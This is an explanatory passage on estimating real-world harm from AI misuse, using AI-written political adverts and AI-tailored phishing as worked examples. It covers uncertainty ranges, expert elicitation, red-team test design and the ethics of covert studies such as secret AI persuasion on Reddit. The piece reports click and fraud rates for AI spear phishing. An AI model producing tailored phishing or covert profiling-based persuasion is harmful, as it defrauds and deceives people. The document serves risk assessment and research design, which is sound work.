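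Simon and Altay describe a large experiment that removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

Even a reliable figure for votes won by AI adverts would not be the added effect, because campaigns would have filled much of the same airtime with ordinary adverts:

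> added votes = voters reached × (effect of the AI advert − effect of the advert it replaced)

If the two adverts are equally persuasive, using the AI version wins no extra votes, however much the campaign spends on showing it. Its only advantage may be that it was cheaper to make. The election result also can't show whether the AI version added votes, since a party can lose even when its adverts win it votes.

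The published tallies cover spending, numbers of adverts and disclosure, but not changes in votes. The closest experimental evidence from the same season is the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues. It found little effect, but it tested a chatbot's hints about basic income rather than adverts about candidates.

An advert can also mislead people without changing their vote. PolitiFact describes a series of AI adverts mocking James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. In one, a lifelike copy of him says that Jesus was "a radical feminist". Supporters and opponents who believe he said it may still vote as they had planned. To measure this harm, researchers would have to ask viewers what they think he said.

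## Combine the estimates into a range, and design a better demonstration

A forecaster who has adjusted every term in the harm chain still has to combine them into an estimate that somebody can act on. In a hypothetical red-team demonstration, 100 volunteers receive phishing emails an AI system tailored to them, and 40 click the link. Studies can easily produce a figure that high. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations of AI-written spear phishing, though they were answering a survey rather than reading their own email.

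The target setting is one country over one year, with its present defences. The targets are workers with some personal information online. The attackers are criminals who now send everybody the same email and want to get into people's accounts at a payment company. Someone who multiplied the 40% click rate by 10 million emails and a loss of $1,100 per click would predict $4.4 billion in harm.

### One forecast from start to finish

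The forecaster gives each term a central value and a range that, in their judgment, has a 90% chance of containing the truth:

| Term | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 3.3 million | 10 million | 30 million | All assumed |
| Share that reach an inbox | 25% | 50% | 96% | High: Czybik and colleagues; others assumed |
| Extra clicks per 100 people reached | 1.1 | 4.5 | 18 | Central and high: Czybik and colleagues; low assumed |
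| Share of clicks that end in fraud | 2.35% | 7.4% | 22% | Low: Heiding and colleagues; central: Oest and colleagues; high assumed |
| Loss per fraud | $200 | $1,100 | $6,000 | Low: Herley and Florêncio; central: FBI complaints; high assumed |

The estimate of extra clicks comes from the university experiment, in which 10.4% of staff clicked on AI emails and 5.9% of comparable staff clicked on generic ones. Those rates already include people who never opened the email, so the forecaster shouldn't discount for them again. The high value is what the AI would achieve if it wrote as well as the study's human author, whose emails Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound for better models. Unwarned workers might click more often than that.

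For the next term, Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of visitors to the phishing pages they tracked later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This figure is more relevant than the rates Heiding and colleagues used, which came from legitimate websites. The central loss is the FBI's $216 million in phishing and spoofing losses divided by 191,561 complaints, a count from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). This average is too low in that it includes people who lost nothing, but victims of small frauds may not bother to complain, which would push it too high.

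The forecaster assumes that without AI the same criminals would have sent 10 million generic emails:

> with AI: 10 million × 50% × 10.4% × 7.4% × $1,100 ≈ $42.3 million
>
> without AI: 10 million × 50% × 5.9% × 7.4% × $1,100 ≈ $24.0 million
>
> added harm ≈ $18.3 million

The commentator's $4.4 billion is about 240 times as large. Both lines use the same reach, conversion and loss, so an error in any of them makes the added harm too high or too low by the same proportion. A forecaster who varied them separately in each line could wrongly conclude that AI reduces fraud because the second line happened to get a higher loss per victim.

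### How the uncertainty multiplies

Multiplying all the low values gives about $43,000, and multiplying all the high values gives $6.8 billion. That range is much too wide, because the chance that all five terms are above their high values is about one in 3 million if the errors are independent.

Logarithms give a better range, because they turn multiplication into addition. Suppose each of five terms could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, which is 0.477 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so the forecaster adds their squares and takes the square root:

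> √(5 × 0.477²) ≈ 1.07, and 10^1.07 ≈ 12

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way, far less than 3⁵, or 243. In the phishing forecast, the five terms are uncertain by factors of roughly 3, 2, 4, 3 and 5.5:

> √(0.477² + 0.301² + 0.602² + 0.477² + 0.740²) ≈ 1.21, and 10^1.21 ≈ 16

Dividing and multiplying $18.3 million by 16 gives a range from $1.1 million to about $290 million.

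Errors are often correlated, though. If every pair of the five factor-of-3 errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would be about 70 instead of 12. With perfect correlation, it would be 243. For example, a better model might draw more clicks and also be used by more criminals. A correlation of 0.5 between those two terms would widen the phishing forecast's factor from 16 to 21. But a more enticing email may attract curious people who never type in a password. A correlation of −0.5 between clicks and the share of clicks that end in fraud would narrow the factor to 12.

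Murray and colleagues handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each term and multiplies the values. The method also works with lopsided ranges and with limits, such as the 100% cap on the share of emails that can reach an inbox. In each draw, they take every term from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about one term stays pessimistic about the rest. Drawing each term from a different expert would make the errors look more independent than they are.

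### Which term could change the decision?

Imagine an official who is considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and would prevent half of the added harm. It pays for itself if the added harm is more than $40 million. The official changes one term at a time and leaves the others at their central values:

| Term changed | Added harm at low value | Added harm at high value |
|---|---|---|
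| Emails sent | $6 million | $55 million |
| Share that reach an inbox | $9 million | $35 million |
| Extra clicks | $4 million | $73 million |
| Share of clicks that end in fraud | $6 million | $54 million |
| Loss per fraud | $3 million | $100 million |

The loss per fraud adds the most uncertainty, and reach is the only term that couldn't raise the total above $40 million by itself. Knowing the number of extra clicks exactly would narrow the forecast's uncertainty from a factor of 16 to a factor of 11, while knowing the loss exactly would narrow it to a factor of 9. So a larger click test would help less than good bank data on losses. In Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing one of them exactly would still have left much of it.

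The central estimate seems to count against the safeguard, because half of $18.3 million is less than $20 million. But the central estimate is a median, and very high outcomes pull the average well above it. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale:

> average = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln 16 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.69

This gives an average of about $76 million, so the safeguard would save $38 million on average and cost $20 million. The added harm has only about a 32% chance of exceeding $40 million, so the official would probably lose money in a given year, but the bad years would be expensive enough to justify the cost.

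This conclusion is fragile because about half of the $76 million comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, where the forecaster has the least evidence and the bell curve may not apply. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extremes separately. They also note that some decision-makers may want to know the probability that harm exceeds a set amount, rather than the average harm.

### Add a late defence and a rush of attackers

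The forecast so far assumes that defences and the number of attackers stay the same all year. Murray and colleagues also left out new defences, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Defence and competition can push the total in opposite directions, so a single discount factor may not account for both.

For the late defence, assume that banks introduce a check that prevents 90% of the added harm from then on. For the rush, assume that attackers send ten times as many emails and that the click rate falls from 10.4% to 4% as people tire of them. The harm with AI is then $163 million. The harm without AI stays at $24 million, because AI caused the rush.

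| Added harm | No new check | Check after nine months | Check after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of emails | $18 million | $14 million | $6 million |
| Ten times as many emails | $139 million | $108 million | $45 million |

A forecaster who kept the original number of emails might multiply $18.3 million by 0.4 for crowding and by 0.325 for a check after three months. The result is $2.4 million, about a nineteenth of the $45 million in the table. The discounts are reasonable, but the forecaster has counted the lower click rate that a rush of emails would cause and left out the extra emails.

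The table also helps with planning. The official might decide against the safeguard for now but agree to reconsider if banks report a sharp rise in attempts.

### Ask experts for the missing terms

Some terms have no data, so a forecaster has to ask people who know the field, and their answers can vary widely. Chen and colleagues asked specialists how much of an advert's effect would survive outside a survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, and reporting just the median of 14% would hide this disagreement. The highest answer was 60 times the lowest, while the widest range in the phishing forecast, for the loss per fraud, covers a factor of 30.

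The experts may also have considered different factors, with one thinking, for example, about viewers who look away and another about how quickly the effect fades. Asking them separately about attention, fading and differences between people would show where they disagree and help the forecaster avoid discounting for the same thing twice.

Murray and colleagues used a more careful procedure with their nine cybersecurity experts:

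1. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts discuss the estimates in a workshop led by experienced forecasters.
3. Each expert privately gives a final estimate.

The procedure takes weeks or months, and a single attack scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Only nine of the 43 invited experts took part. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study on AI and cybercrime, seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question. Experts who can spare the time may not be typical of their field.

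Experts can give careless answers even when the procedure is careful. One of Murray and colleagues' experts gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should also have been less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

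Experience with large programmes may help more than general expertise. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the nudge units' trials, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median forecast was 4 points overall, but 1.95 among people who ran nudges for a living. For phishing, that suggests asking people who handle fraud cases at banks as well as people who test AI models. A forecaster can also ask every expert to predict a few cases with known results, and give more weight to the experts who predict them well.

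AI models are a cheap alternative to human experts, but Murray and colleagues found that the two agreed mainly on probabilities. The models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The models also disagreed with one another less than the experts did, so a forecaster who relied on them could get a range that is too low and too narrow.

### Test under the conditions an attacker will face

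A better demonstration can replace some of these guesses with measurements. In the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List (2024) argue that before testing an idea, researchers should ask why it might fail at scale. The usual trial compares the idea under ideal conditions with doing nothing. They recommend adding an "option C", a version of the idea tested under the constraints it would face in wide use.

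When List and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago, for instance, they recruited the mix of teachers who would normally apply to work in such a district, rather than only outstanding ones, because thousands of schools could never all hire outstanding teachers. By contrast, engineers tested a smart thermostat at its best settings. It saved energy in those tests, but most customers switched those settings off.

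A red team of leading experts with unlimited time may get results that ordinary attackers can't. The team could add a second version of its test, in which people with ordinary skills and a fixed budget run the attack and the usual email filter stays on. Suppose that, per 1,000 emails sent, the ideal version produces 120 more clicks than generic emails and the constrained version produces 20 more. The discount factor for those constraints is then 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, which the red team has measured instead of asking experts to guess.

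The weak terms in the phishing forecast suggest other changes to the design:

- **Measure reach as well as effect.** A red team could have the spam filter let through a random half of its emails and count how many of the rest arrive. It should also record how many people type something into a dummy login page, without storing what they type.
- **Include a baseline.** Random groups should receive the generic email that criminals send now and an email from a skilled human writer, under the same conditions as the AI email.
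- **Test likely victims, with safeguards.** According to AARP, Americans aged 60 and over reported about 60% more in online losses in 2025 than in 2024. A test on students can't show how they would respond. Older volunteers should agree to take part beforehand, never risk any money, and have someone to call if an email upsets them.
- **Get loss data from elsewhere.** A red team can't ethically empty anyone's account, but it could work with a financial company, as Oest and colleagues did.

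Repeating the test at several workplaces often improves the estimate more than testing more people at one. Suppose the true increase in click rate varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A test on 7,700 people at one workplace would estimate the average across workplaces with a standard error of about 3.1 points. Testing 770 people at each of ten randomly chosen workplaces would lower it to 1.1 points. Adding people at the first workplace would barely help, because nearly all of the error comes from not knowing how far that workplace is from the average.

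All of this costs more than a quick demonstration. Al-Ubaydli and List warn that expensive trials tend to favour famous researchers and wealthy institutions, and in AI safety that could mean leaving the testing to the companies that make the models. Enlarging the test in stages keeps the early costs down. A red team might start with 200 people at one site and continue to 2,000 people at five sites only if the result could still change a decision. Before each stage, the team should write down what it expects to find. If the effect is repeatedly smaller than predicted, the forecaster has reason to expect it to shrink further after deployment.

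The problem is common enough to plan for. ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*, a summary of a 2024 paper by List, reports that 50% to 90% of programmes lose some of their effect when they grow.

### How far realism can go

The most realistic test is one that people don't know about, but it is also the hardest to justify. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran from November 2024 to March 2025. They secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. For some comments, an AI model first guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person receiving the reply from that person's past posts. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, a researcher checked each comment for harmful content,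 and the team planned to tell the forum afterward. Moderators and users objected strongly when they found out.

The researchers justified the secrecy by arguing that paid participants know they are being watched, which may change how they respond. That is a weakness of most persuasion studies. But the forum's users had no chance to refuse, and they had not shared their opinions to help a machine profile them and try to change their minds. People who learn that a discussion partner was an AI system may also trust other members less, a harm that extends to users who never received one of the comments.

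Running the experiment in secret also didn't produce a figure that a forecaster could apply to the public. Users marked 18% of the personalised AI comments as having changed their view, compared with 3% of human comments. But these users had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, which most voters don't do. The AI system also drafted 16 replies to each post and picked the best, while the human figure covers all ordinary comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the 18% is too high.

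Czybik and colleagues also didn't ask for individual consent or let employees opt out, but their safeguards were stronger. The elected staff council had approved the phishing training that included the experiment, and employees knew that test emails were coming. The researchers read every AI email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that no manager could punish anyone, but this also meant that nobody could withdraw their data. They call this one possible compromise and advise against treating it as a template.

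Telling people in advance makes a test less realistic. In an experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite, people who had received no warning clicked more often. A forecaster can adjust for this without deceiving anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Volunteers could consent to receive test emails sometime in the next six months, and researchers could send them at random times. If the click rate rises with the time since consent, the trend gives a rough idea of how people behave once they stop expecting a test. A forum could do the same by asking members whether they would accept some AI-written replies during the coming year.

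Some tests shouldn't be run, even if skipping them leaves a term in the estimate uncertain. For example, researchers shouldn't secretly try to sway real voters before an election, or send fake investment offers to people who have just lost their savings. In those cases, a wide range based on police and bank records is better than a precise figure from an experiment that harms people.

### What to publish

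A published demonstration should report:

- the target setting, including the skill, time and budget of the attackers it represents
- how many versions of the attack the testers tried, and how they chose the ones they report
- how they recruited participants, how many refused or dropped out, and what participants knew beforehand
- which normal defences were on and which were off
- the number of people at every stage, from emails sent to details entered, at each site
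- the same numbers for people who received the non-AI baseline
- a range for every term the test didn't measure, with each value marked as sourced or assumed
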